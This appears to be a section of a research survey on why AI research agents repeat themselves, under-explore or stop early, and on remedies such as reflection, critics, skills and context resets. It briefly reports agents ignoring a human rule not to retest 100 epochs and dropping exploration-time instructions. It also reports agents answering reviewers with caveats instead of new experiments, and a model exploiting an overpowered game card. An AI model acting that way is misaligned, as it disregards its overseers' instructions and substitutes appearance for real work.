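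### Text already in the context becomes likelier

A language model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the text in its context. If a sentence already appears in the context, the model usually gives a higher probability to repeating it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability a language model gives to each of its words. They used a model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, and repeated 1,000 sentences from each of three collections up to 100 times. After a single repetition, the probability had risen for more than 90% of the words. It kept rising with further copies and then leveled off, even when the "sentence" was a string of random words. It rose fastest for sentences that had a high probability from the start. A model's own output consists largely of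 high-probability text, so the model is especially prone to repeating itself.

A language model can become more likely to repeat an action after seeing that it failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model saw a record that ended with a faulty tool call and the resulting error message. Among four candidate calls for the next step, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Most of the increase remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had arrived, and the wording of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, but quoting the failed call inside the message, as Python's error reports often do, made a repeat slightly more likely.

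The study of looping agents by Chen and colleagues suggests keeping failed steps in the context, although the previous point seems to favor deleting them. At each of 300 moments from runs of Qwen3-8B, they sampled the model's next step eight times with the record of its latest tool call in the context and eight times without it. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

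The two results are compatible because the calls had different origins. Gumaan made the faulty calls by damaging correct ones. None of the models would have written such a call as its first choice, so putting one into the context suggested it. In the looping study the model had chosen the call itself, so deleting the record put it back in much the same situation, and it often made the same choice. When one of Gumaan's models worked freely on its own tasks, deleting the failed steps raised the share of failures that were exact repeats from 31% to 80%. That model always wrote its most probable text, so an identical context produced an identical call.

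A research agent chooses its own tweaks, so it will probably propose some of them again if its notes leave them out. But notes that reproduce every tweak in full fill the context with examples for the agent to imitate.

### Long runs and missing history

These experiments measured exact repetition, but an agent whose results have stopped improving usually tries a new tweak each time. The evidence from longer runs is less rigorous. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, describes an agent playing Pokémon. Once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, although the model can take in more than a million. The report calls this observation anecdotal.

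*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates from annotated failures that agents appeared to be building on their own earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). The paper acknowledges that deciding which step was a mistake is subjective in such tasks. A hard task can also produce a string of mistakes that don't cause one another.

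*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the test closest to actual research, compared three ways of showing an agent its past attempts in an automated research loop.

- The baseline kept about six recent attempts in full and dropped everything older. This took about 18,400 tokens.
- Compaction merged all the older attempts into one summary of limited length, for a total of about 12,100 tokens.
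- "Folding" gave the agent access to far more of the old attempts in the same 12,100 tokens.

During the first tenth of the run, the agent set new best scores about equally often with the baseline, compaction and folding. After that, folding produced new bests about 18% more often than the baseline and 24% more often than compaction. If context length had been the main problem, compaction should have done as well as folding. In this loop, not knowing what it had tried seems to have hurt the agent more than the length of its context did. But all these contexts were far shorter than the ones in which the Pokémon agent began to repeat itself, so a very long history may still cause problems.

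Missing records don't explain every repeat either. In the looping study, a quarter of the runs with a compressed history repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. Chen and colleagues also examined 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped. The model gave the step that later broke the loop a higher probability than the looping step only 49.6% of the time, which is about chance.

### Too little exploration

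The standard test of exploration is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the option it picks. Suppose button A pays out 60% of the time and button B 40%. The agent presses each once, then always presses the one with the better average so far. In 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4), A fails on its first press and B pays. A's average is then zero and B's can never fall to zero, so the agent presses B forever. It has abandoned the better option after one failed press and persists with the worse one.

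*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. The models often settled on one option early and never tried the best one again. The only combination of model and prompt that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 reasoning step by step, with the history already condensed into counts and averages for each option. This suggests that the models struggled partly with keeping a tally, which a scaffold can do for them.

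These models are now old, and slot machines differ from research in an important way. A player learns nothing about button B by pressing button A, whereas a researcher who sees one approach fail can often infer something about the others. But newer models have also failed to learn from repeated attempts in a richer setting. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research organization Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could write down lessons in a scratchpad, yet had not improved after 30 games. The models may have explored too little, or they may have explored enough and drawn the wrong lessons.

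In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) offer a simple arithmetic explanation for why training would produce a model that prefers easy steps. Suppose that in the training text the next step makes progress 70% of the time, and is an easy one, such as restating a known fact or going back to the start, 30% of the time. The right progress step depends on details that the model can't make out, so it can't tell which of five candidates is right. Training therefore leads it to give each candidate an equal 14%. The easy step is the same whatever those details are, so it keeps its 30%. A model that always writes its most probable text will then take the easy step every time, even though its training text mostly showed progress.

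They created this situation in an artificial task, finding a path through a graph with five branches, and the small models they trained on it did keep going back to the start. Existing reasoning models showed a similar pattern on AIME mathematics problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to imitate a larger one, got stuck in a loop in 30% of its answers when it always chose the most probable next token, compared with 4% for the larger model. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. When the researchers gave the larger model one of the small model's answers, cut off just before the loop began, it continued and made progress.

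The same arithmetic may explain why Safdar and Saadeldin's agent wrote that it should pivot and then proposed another variant. Changing a learning rate is a sensible step in nearly any project, but the right pivot depends on the project. A model could put most of its probability on pivoting and still give each particular pivot less probability than the next tweak. This is a conjecture, and it is weaker because there are also many possible tweaks. Larger models also looped less in every family that Pipis and colleagues compared, so the effect may be small in the strongest models.

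Making the model's choices more random reduced the looping, but the small models' answers were still much longer than the larger model's. Randomness lets the model sometimes pick a step that makes progress, without making it better at recognizing which step is right.

### Switching too soon within a chain of reasoning

A model can also abandon ideas while it is thinking, before it runs anything. Wang and colleagues (2025) call this *underthinking* in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They tested open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on hard mathematics and science questions. They then divided each answer into lines of thought, which often begin with a word like "alternatively". Wrong answers switched between lines far more often than right ones. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line that other language models judged correct.

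Their score for underthinking measures how much of a wrong answer came after the first good idea. If the answer is T tokens long and the first correct line ends at token t, the score is

1 − t/T

and it is zero if no line was correct. A wrong answer of 8,000 tokens whose first correct line ended at token 1,000 scores 0.875, because seven-eighths of the text came after the model had found a good approach and left it.

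Hard questions probably cause both switching between lines of thought and wrong answers, so the link between the two doesn't show that switching does harm. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the team lowered the probability of words that open a new line of thought. The model stayed with its current line longer, and its accuracy improved without retraining.

Early abandonment in a research run looks similar to underthinking, but the two may have different causes. A model that drops a line of reasoning loses a few seconds of work and has no new evidence, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected their ideas after experiments that gave real but weak results. Underthinking might explain why they didn't check whether a failed experiment had been a fair test, since checking would have meant staying with the idea longer. Nobody has tested this by applying the same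 intervention to an agent doing research.

Counting switches can also mislead. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several times. The model was following one faulty path repeatedly, but a simple count would class it as switching too much. A penalty on new starts wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

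### Misjudging when the work is finished

Most agents decide when to end their own runs, so they can stop early by mistaking unfinished work for finished work. Even a small error rate adds up on a long task. If an agent checks its work after every round and makes this mistake 10% of the time, the chance that it stops too early within ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. On a task that needs only two rounds, the chance is 19%, so a test made of short tasks would mostly hide the problem. These figures assume that the checks are independent. An agent that has judged a piece of work correctly once will probably do so again, so the true figure for ten rounds should be lower.

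Kirgis and colleagues report from their earlier reliability tests that leading models succeed at tasks more often than they used to but are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded. This can't fully explain why their research agents stopped, because the agents' own reports at the original deadline showed that the papers fell short of the goal. Both agents reported that their own reviewer had given the paper a weak reject, and they listed what they would do with more time.

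The team suspects instead that models learned their sense of time from human writing. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and used five, which fits this explanation, but it may have based its plan on the 48-hour rule in its instructions.

Other observations suggest that human writing can't be the only cause. GPT-6 Astra kept to requested working times far better than Claude Fable 5.1, though both models presumably learned from much the same writing. In pilot runs, Claude Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode handed in papers within a few days. In the main runs on the same two questions, with reasoning set to extra high, it worked much closer to the deadline. The team had also revised the scaffold in between, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. A direct test would describe the same budget to agents either as six days or as a number of experiments, and compare how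 much of it they use.

### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. Automatic scoring is easiest on tasks with a clear finish, such as making a program pass its tests. An agent trained on such tasks gains nothing by continuing after it passes, and it may rarely meet a task where the best choice after several days of work is to start again. If each small improvement raises its score, it may also learn to prefer small, safe improvements.

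This explanation is conjecture when applied to research agents. The nearest experiment comes from the study of looping agents. Chen and colleagues collected moments when Qwen3-8B had repeated itself, paired each repeated step with the model's own later step that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the later one. The pairs did not indicate whether the agent solved the task. At new points where the original model had looped, the training raised the share of next steps that ended the task with a final answer from 3.6% to 24.0%. A different method, which only penalized repetition, raised it to 26.0%.

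Training aimed at one habit changed how readily the model stopped. The average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7, while the success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of the dropped steps had not been helping on these tasks. With larger versions of the model, success rose by about seven percentage points as runs got shorter. A research agent that stops this readily might also quit when its next attempt would have worked, and short tool tasks can't show how often that would happen.

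Rewarding success may also shorten runs. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of attempts ranked by whether they solved the task, its runs fell to 11.0 steps with almost the same success rate. Those runs also contained fewer loops, so they may be shorter only because the model repeated itself less.

The idea that training teaches agents to prefer small measurable gains has weaker support still. By Pipis and colleagues' arithmetic, agents would prefer safe steps even without being rewarded for them. Open-ended research has no easily obtained score to train on, so agents plausibly get most of their practice on other tasks. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could supply such a score if they were reliable, but the team's runs couldn't establish that the reviewers were.

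### What each cause would leave in a log

| Cause | Sign in the log | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context becomes likelier | Near-copies of recent steps, more of them as the context grows; or old ideas that come back after compaction has removed them | Change what the context contains, for example by keeping a short description of every past attempt |
| Too little exploration | Options in the plan that the agent tried once or never; nearly the same proposal each time someone samples the next step again | A tally of tries and results kept outside the model, and a rule that gives neglected options a turn |
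| Switching too soon | Ideas that appear in the agent's reasoning and vanish before any experiment, or after a very small one | A minimum test before the agent may drop an idea |
| Misjudging completion or time | A completion report alongside a list of unfinished work; planned hours far above the hours used | A separate check before the run can end, and a budget stated in experiments |
| Training | The same habit with different scaffolds, prompts and empty contexts | Retraining or a different model, with scaffold rules as a stopgap |

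The same behavior can have more than one cause. If an agent proposes an idea that it rejected two days earlier, the supervisor should look at the exact text the scaffold sent to the model just before the proposal. Better notes may solve the problem if that text didn't include the rejection, but more notes are unlikely to help if it included the rejection in full.

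## Asking the agent to reflect, and giving it a critic

When an agent is stuck or has just dropped a good idea, the remedy that takes the least compute is to have a language model read the record of the run and write down what went wrong, which uses a few thousand tokens and no GPU time. Researchers have tried versions of this since 2023. The results depend on the source of the criticism, what evidence the critic has, and whether the agent has to act on the criticism.

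### How reflection works

In *reflection*, a model reads the record of one attempt and writes a lesson for the next. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built the best-known version, which runs in five steps:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the scaffold records every action and its result.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. The evaluator can be a check against the correct answer, a simple rule or a language model.
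3. A language model reads the record, the verdict and any earlier lessons, and writes a short new lesson, such as which action caused the failure and what to do instead.
4. The scaffold stores the lesson, usually keeping only the latest one to three.
5. The scaffold resets the task, and the agent tries again with the lessons in its context.

Shinn and colleagues tested this on 134 household tasks in a text simulator, with a simple rule as the evaluator. The agent had to stop and reflect if it repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of the tasks within twelve rounds. A comparison agent also started over whenever the rule was triggered, but it wrote no lessons and stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The lessons therefore helped more than retrying alone.

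A household task ends in a clear success or failure, and the record usually shows which action went wrong. Research experiments are often unclear on both points. After experiment 1, the bird-song agent could have written "large networks don't suit bird recordings" or "the large network had too little data". Both lessons fit a score of 61.0%, but if the agent recorded the wrong one, it would follow a mistaken rule for the rest of the run because of one weak test.

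*Self-Refine* (2023) describes a simpler loop that needs no evaluator. One model writes an answer, then gives feedback on it and rewrites it until a stopping condition is met. The examples include making a chatbot's reply more engaging and making a program run faster.

### When self-correction made answers worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how well models correct their answers using only their own judgment. They had each of four models answer a set of questions, review its answers for problems, and answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after two rounds of this.

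| Model | School mathematics, first answer | After two rounds | Common-sense questions, first answer | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Every model did worse after reviewing its own answers. When GPT-3.5 changed a math answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't tell whether their reasoning was right.

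Some simple algebra gives the condition for a review to help. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

a − a·s + (1 − a)·f

which is higher than a only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). At GPT-3.5's 75.9%, the review has to fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At GPT-4's 95.5%, it has to do so at 21 times the rate. The better the first decision usually is, the more reliable a critic has to be before it does any good.

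Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues criticized Reflexion's question-answering test for this. When revision stopped at the correct answer, GPT-3.5's score in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. They also found that some of Self-Refine's gains came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, a better first prompt scored 81.8 without revision, and revising lowered the score to 75.1.

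Debate among copies of one model didn't solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized each other for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, and got 83.0% of math problems right. A majority vote among nine separate answers was right on 88.2%.

These models are now at least three years old, and newer ones often check their work as they reason, so the percentages are out of date. The condition for a useful review still holds, and it applies to research if the "answer" is a decision to continue or abandon an approach.

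### Three kinds of critic

A critic can differ from the agent in two ways, by having a different context or by being a different model or a person.

| Critic | What it reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check (same model, same context) | The whole run, including the agent's reasons for each choice | It has no new information, and the agent's own arguments surround the question |
| Fresh copy (same model, empty context) | Only what the scaffold passes on | It has the same habits from training, and may not know why the agent rejected something |
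| Outside critic (different model, or a person) | Whatever the scaffold or the person selects | It costs more, and another model may share much of the same training text |

Kirgis and colleagues' reviewing subagents were similar to the fresh copy, because they saw only the finished paper. The agents mostly responded to the reviews with caveats, so a more perceptive critic would probably not have saved those papers.

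The 2026 experiments on long runs each used one kind of critic, on different tasks and with different models, so they can show whether a particular arrangement helped but not how the three kinds compare.

### A planning prompt in seven Kaggle contests

Yan and colleagues tried to make Codex work more like strong human contestants. They added about 1,000 tokens of guidance to the agent's instructions at the start of each twelve-hour run. They told the agent to avoid patterns such as five hyperparameter tweaks in a row, to adopt practices such as combining several models within the first quarter of the time, and to give up on any software installation problem that took more than 30 minutes.

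The scaffold then interrupted the agent every 30 minutes with a reminder. In the prompts Yan and colleagues published, the reminder is a shorter list of seven questions. Six are about technique, such as whether the agent checks its model on several splits of the data. The seventh is whether the agent has been stuck on the same kind of task for three or more steps.

One comparison run in each contest had neither the block nor the reminders, and another kept the 30-minute schedule but not the planning content. Two numbers in a cell come from two separate runs.

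| Contest | Neither | Planning prompt | Schedule without the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating questions and answers | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Scoring essays | 0.771 | 0.817, 0.808 | 0.796 |
| Classifying brain activity (lower is better) | 1.050 | 0.718 | 1.377 |
| Reading medical images | 0.545 | 0.877 | 0.583 |
| Predicting credit default | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.022 |
| Rating text difficulty (lower is better) | 0.510 | 0.505, 0.517 | 0.512 |
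| Predicting patient survival | 0.675 | 0.670, 0.680 | 0.670 |

Scores improved in five contests, stayed within noise in two, and got worse in none. Yan and colleagues estimated the noise at roughly 0.01 from two contests in which they ran the prompt twice. Most results in the table come from single runs.

The schedule alone beat the baseline by 0.017 to 0.038 in three contests, although the paper says it scored at or below the baseline everywhere. In essay scoring, it produced more than half of the full prompt's gain. But it did much worse on brain activity and almost nothing for credit default, so the prompt's content mattered more than the interruption.

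The two largest gains, in credit default and medical images, came where the ordinary run had barely produced a working solution. The ordinary credit run made only five edits in twelve hours. In these contests the prompt may have helped mainly by getting the agent to a sound basic model, rather than by helping it leave a plateau. The prompt also contained much advice on how to win Kaggle contests, so its success is weak evidence that reflection itself helps. An agent on a new research question would need different advice, which perhaps nobody could write.

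### What the prompt could not change

The prompt worked best on habits that it named and the agent didn't already have. Codex had spent much of its time reweighting models in an ensemble, and this fell to about a fifth of its former rate. Small early edits rose from almost none to more than the top human rate.

For two other habits, the instructions missed the human level. The prompt banned checking a model on a single held-out part of the data, and the agent stopped completely, although strong contestants still do this in about a quarter of their versions. The prompt also asked for cross-validation, but this had no effect because Codex was already using it at least as much as people did. Yan and colleagues explain the overshoot by arguing that a ban gives the agent a direction for change but no target level.

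Even with the prompt, the agent also switched between kinds of work less often than people do. Yan and colleagues assigned each version of the code to one of four modes, such as training a model or combining predictions, and counted how often the main mode changed from one version to the next. People changed mode on 13% to 14% of steps, while Codex did so on 7.1% without the prompt and 2.2% with it.

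The prompt had told the agent to cycle through validation, features, models and ensembles, and the half-hourly reminder included a question about getting stuck. The rate may have fallen partly because the prompt also asked for many small edits, and extra edits lower the rate even if the number of changes stays the same. The fall is still hard to reconcile with an agent that answered the seventh question honestly and acted on the answer.

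### Skills for science tasks

The team behind *Automating ML for Science* used a similar approach on its twenty scientific benchmarks. The agents had twelve hours and eight GPUs to improve on a published model. Reading the logs, the team found three recurring problems:

- *Miscalibrated novelty.* Agents presented standard techniques as creative ideas. Claude Code repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule, a long-established way of lowering the learning rate during training, as a breakthrough.
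- *Idle GPUs.* Agents often ran experiments one after another when they could have run them at the same time, or started jobs that competed for the same processors.
- *Exploration collapse.* Agents began with varied ideas, found something that worked, and then narrowed their search to settings and ensembles. An agent that found a helpful activation function in the first hour would often spend the rest of the run tuning learning rates and random seeds around it.

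The team wrote a *skill* for each problem, which is a short document of instructions that the agent loads when needed. The ideation skill had the agent search the literature at the start and plan bold ideas alongside safe ones. It also gave the agent the persona of a "crazy research scientist" who despises hyperparameter tuning. The experiment-management skill covered monitoring and sharing the GPUs, and gave priority to ambitious experiments. To counter exploration collapse, the scaffold prompted the agent every hour to check itself with questions such as "Am I designing creative experiments, or just tweaking hyperparameters?"

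| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean improvement over the published models, without skills | 10.4% | 4.4% |
| Mean improvement with skills | 20.1% | 8.1% |
| Benchmarks on which the skills helped | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The averages nearly doubled, but a few benchmarks account for much of the rise. For Opus, the skills added less than four points on half of the benchmarks, and the median improvement went from 5.6% to about 8.5%. For Codex, nearly half of the rise came from one set of tasks on images of Mars, and it did worse with the skills on eight benchmarks. The team wrote the skills mainly for Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference.

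The best single result involved a change of approach on a task to predict how power flows through an electrical grid. Without the skills, Opus added the error in the physical power balance as an extra training term and cut that error by 64.4%. With them, it recognized that the balance follows from Kirchhoff's laws, the basic rules of electrical circuits. It therefore trained the network mainly on the physics, without labeled answers, then refined each prediction with the power-flow equations, which cut the error by 91.0%. Codex did worse with the skills, going from a 4.6% improvement to a result 12.8% worse than the published model.

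The team's main results don't separate the effects of the three skills, so the gain could come from the literature search, the better use of GPUs or the hourly questions. There is reason to doubt the questions in particular, because an agent that thinks a standard learning-rate schedule is a breakthrough may well answer "yes" when asked whether its experiments are creative. A question about facts in the log, such as how many of the last ten experiments changed only a configuration file, would be harder to get wrong.

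### A recommender that stalled until new agents joined

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of agent research on Amazon's book recommendations. In the more compute-intensive of the two projects, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The agent had to design *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent books so that similar books lie close together. The score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books nearest to the one they bought.

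Engineers had spent four weeks building a baseline by hand. The agents' best scores rose in stages:

| Setup | Best Recall@6 | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' baseline | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| One agent, changing settings only | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| One agent, rewriting the training code | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| The same, plus a Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| The same, plus a Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82× |

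The *Code Fixer* reads each new training script before it runs and repairs bugs, such as code that would make a job use only one of its eight GPUs. An earlier version, called the Reviewer, only described the bugs, and the research agent had to correct them. In one campaign the Reviewer returned unreadable output 14 times in a row, and the research agent put the same forbidden file operation back into its code six times in four iterations. Chandran and colleagues replaced the Reviewer with the Code Fixer, which corrected 14 bugs in its first pass.

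The *Criticizer* runs only when progress plateaus, meaning the best score has risen by less than 8% over the last five experiments. It writes two to five sentences that point to a different part of the design space, and the research agent has to turn them into code. Chandran and colleagues also tried a window of three experiments, which reacted to noise, and one of eight, which reacted after the agent had wasted a lot of computing time.

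In the sixth run, the research agent spent several experiments combining the same compressed inputs in different ways, and the gains shrank. The Criticizer wrote that the problem was how the inputs represented each book, and told the agent to build explicit descriptions of which books customers buy together. Over the next three experiments the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98%, and later experiments built on that change to reach 6.90%.

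The Criticizer was Claude Opus 4.6 and the research agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the criticism came from a different model, though one from the same company. Opus was also the more capable model, and it might have had the same idea if it had done the research itself, but nobody tested that.

The stages also ran one after another in a single campaign, so the later ones could build on everything the earlier ones had found. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a controlled comparison. The 6.90% comes from the best of eleven evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline. If the 5.48% came from a typical date, adding the Criticizer raised the ratio to baseline from 1.45 to 1.63, about half the increase shown in the table.

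The research agent also made one large change without any criticism. The engineers' system covered only about 17% of the catalog, because the other books had no record of customers buying them alongside anything else. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and proposed embeddings based on each book's text, which raised coverage 5.8-fold. Chandran and colleagues think this was possible because the agent's instructions happened to include statistics about the data. Showing an agent more facts about its problem may sometimes help as much as criticizing its choices.

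### Thirty games with a notebook

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that three models didn't improve over 30 games of Earthborne Rangers, although they could write notes. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't learned it in training. The models knew that only the last six games would count, so they could experiment in the first 24, but their scores stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert completed.

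The agents based their notes on games with little variety. Players choose a deck of cards before each game, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Even a coarse classification has 32 types of deck, but agents played between half and all of their practice games with their favorite type. Reflecting on 20 games with one deck can't show an agent that another deck is better. An outside audit of the benchmark in July found that agents also left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy.

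Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. This guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21. A later guide, which named a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, helped more.

The July result only partly holds for newer models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing agents that get ten games with agents that get two. In July, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. A supervisor can no longer safely assume that an agent's notes are useless, but should check whether they have changed what the agent does.

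### Writing "pivot" and then not pivoting

In each of these cases, the agent had a written instruction and did not follow it. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ignored its own note to change direction. Chandran and colleagues' agent ignored a rule that people had written. In their cheaper project, training for 100 epochs (passes over the data) had failed, so they put "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test" in the agent's instructions. The agent tested 100 epochs at least six times in all, arguing each time that the context was now different.

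A changed context can be a good reason to retry an idea. For example, blending training images failed on CIFAR-10 and worked on CIFAR-100. But an agent can argue this way for almost any experiment, so the argument is poor evidence that a retry is worthwhile.

A model may favor pivoting in general but still rate each specific pivot as less likely than the next tweak. If so, a note such as "I should try a different approach" will have little effect, because it doesn't name a specific pivot.

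A supervisor can measure how often an agent acts on its reflections by checking, for each reflection that calls for a change, how many of the next three experiments made that change. If the agent usually follows its reflections and still makes no progress, the advice is the problem. If it rarely follows them, better advice won't help until the scaffold does more than display it.

### What makes a critique bind

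A critique affects an agent's work when the next experiment has to address it. The clearest example is Chandran and colleagues' change from the Reviewer to the Code Fixer, which did much the same job but differed in who made the correction. Someone has to be able to check the correction, though. A wrong research direction, unlike most bugs in a training script, isn't a matter of fact, so a critic that rewrites the research plan directly could do a lot of damage.

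To change the agent's direction, it is better for the critic to name one experiment and for the scaffold to enforce it. After experiment 6, the bird-song agent has 10.8 GPU-hours left. A critic that reads only the table of experiments could write "run the large network on all the recordings". The scaffold would then refuse any other job until the agent ran that test or pointed to a result in the log that makes it pointless. The scaffold couldn't enforce "explore more widely" in this way, because nobody could check whether the agent had done it.

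The scaffold should also limit which replies to a reviewer count, or the agent may choose the easiest one, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did when they reworded their papers. If a reviewer writes that the dataset is too small, the scaffold could accept a new experiment or a written refusal, but reject a revision that only adds a caveat.

The timing of a critique affects how often it is right. Suppose a pivot is the right move after 10% of ordinary experiments and 60% of long plateaus, and a critic recommends one in 80% of the cases that need it and 20% of those that don't. If the critic runs after every ordinary experiment, only 31% of the pivots it recommends are correct. If it runs only after long plateaus, 86% are correct, because pivots are needed more often after plateaus. This is a reason to run the critic when a plateau is measured, as Chandran and colleagues did, rather than every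 half hour.

But the threshold has to suit the score. Their rule of 8% relative improvement over five experiments worked for a score that started below 4%. Applied to the bird-song agent at 74.4%, it would treat anything short of 80.4% as stagnation. A better threshold there is how much the score varies between reruns of the current best model.

A binding critique also needs a limit, since the critic can be wrong. Chandran and colleagues' Criticizer withdraws its directive once the agent finds an improvement that it keeps. As printed, the algorithm also reruns the Criticizer after every experiment while the plateau lasts, so it may replace a directive that the agent has tried only once. The critic would then repeat the agent's error of dropping an idea after one weak test. A fixed allowance, such as three experiments or a tenth of the remaining GPU-hours, would give the new direction a fair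 trial and still let the agent return to its old approach if the critic was wrong.

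## Clearing the context and starting again

A critic adds advice to a context that already contains the agent's old arguments. A supervisor can instead remove some or all of that context, in one of three ways, and let the model decide again. Compaction continues the same run from a summary, and a context reset continues it from chosen notes and files. An *independent attempt* gives a new copy of the model only the original brief.

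| | What the model sees next | What it loses | What can still bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary, usually with the latest messages or files | Details that looked minor when the model wrote the summary | The summary's conclusions and the current code |
| Context reset with notes | The chosen notes and files | Everything nobody wrote down, often the reasons for a choice | The notes and the current code |
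| Independent attempt | The brief and the starting files | All the evidence from the first run, including which ideas failed | The brief and the starting files |

None of the three removes habits from training, so even independent attempts can converge on one method, as they did in ResearchGym.

### What compaction leaves out

According to *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Code first trims old tool results and moves large ones out of the context, and summarizes the history only when the window is nearly full. Codex compacts its context at a set limit and keeps the most recent user messages. Both scaffolds compact based on the length of the context, so compaction can happen in the middle of an experiment.

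Once the scaffold has compacted the context, the summary is the only history the model has, and the next compaction summarizes that summary along with whatever came after it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that later compactions can therefore only discard more, and that each one discards details before anyone knows whether the agent will need them. If each compaction keeps a given detail 90% of the time, the detail has a 35% chance of surviving ten of them. *Beyond Compaction* adds that a summary can introduce new errors at a point when the agent has little room left to notice them.

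Agents can also lose track of their instructions when their context is compacted. Kirgis and colleagues report that their two agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time at first but later ignored them, and that only one used the paid outside review available to them. The team blames compaction for at least part of this. A scaffold can avoid the problem by reloading the brief word for word, as the team's Codex run did on every turn.

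Compaction can still be better than running out of context. *CompactionRL* (2026) turned on compaction when testing two models trained without it, which let them work through up to four times as much text. One model's scores on two benchmarks fell, from 52.5 to 48.2 and from 16.9 to 12.4. The other's rose, from 58.3 to 62.5 and from 20.2 to 23.6. Three of the four changes are larger than the variation between runs, so compaction seems to have hurt the first model and helped the second on at least one benchmark.

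### Restating the task in a fresh conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance a fresh context can recover by giving 15 models the same tasks, such as writing a function or solving a word problem, either all at once or spread over several messages. In a problem about making snowballs, the first message asked only how long the job would take, and later ones gave the number made per hour, the number needed and the rate of melting. Spreading out the details lowered scores by 39% on average. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts and then build on the wrong answer.

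The team tried several repairs on two of the models. The table shows average scores on four kinds of task.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Details spread over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread out, with earlier details repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Spread out, then all restated in the same conversation | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| The same details as one list in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

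Restating everything in the same conversation recovered about half of the loss, while starting a new conversation recovered about 93%. Both versions contained the same facts, so the old conversation itself must have been hurting performance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting only the model's own earlier answers recovered part of the loss on math problems. In one case, flawed reasoning from an earlier turn led a model to conclude that the problem was impossible. The TabPFN agent also decided early that its problem was impossible, but it based that conclusion on experiments.

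Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. This keeps the user's information but not the model's earlier answers. For a research agent, the equivalent would be to keep the brief and the measured results and drop the agent's interpretations.

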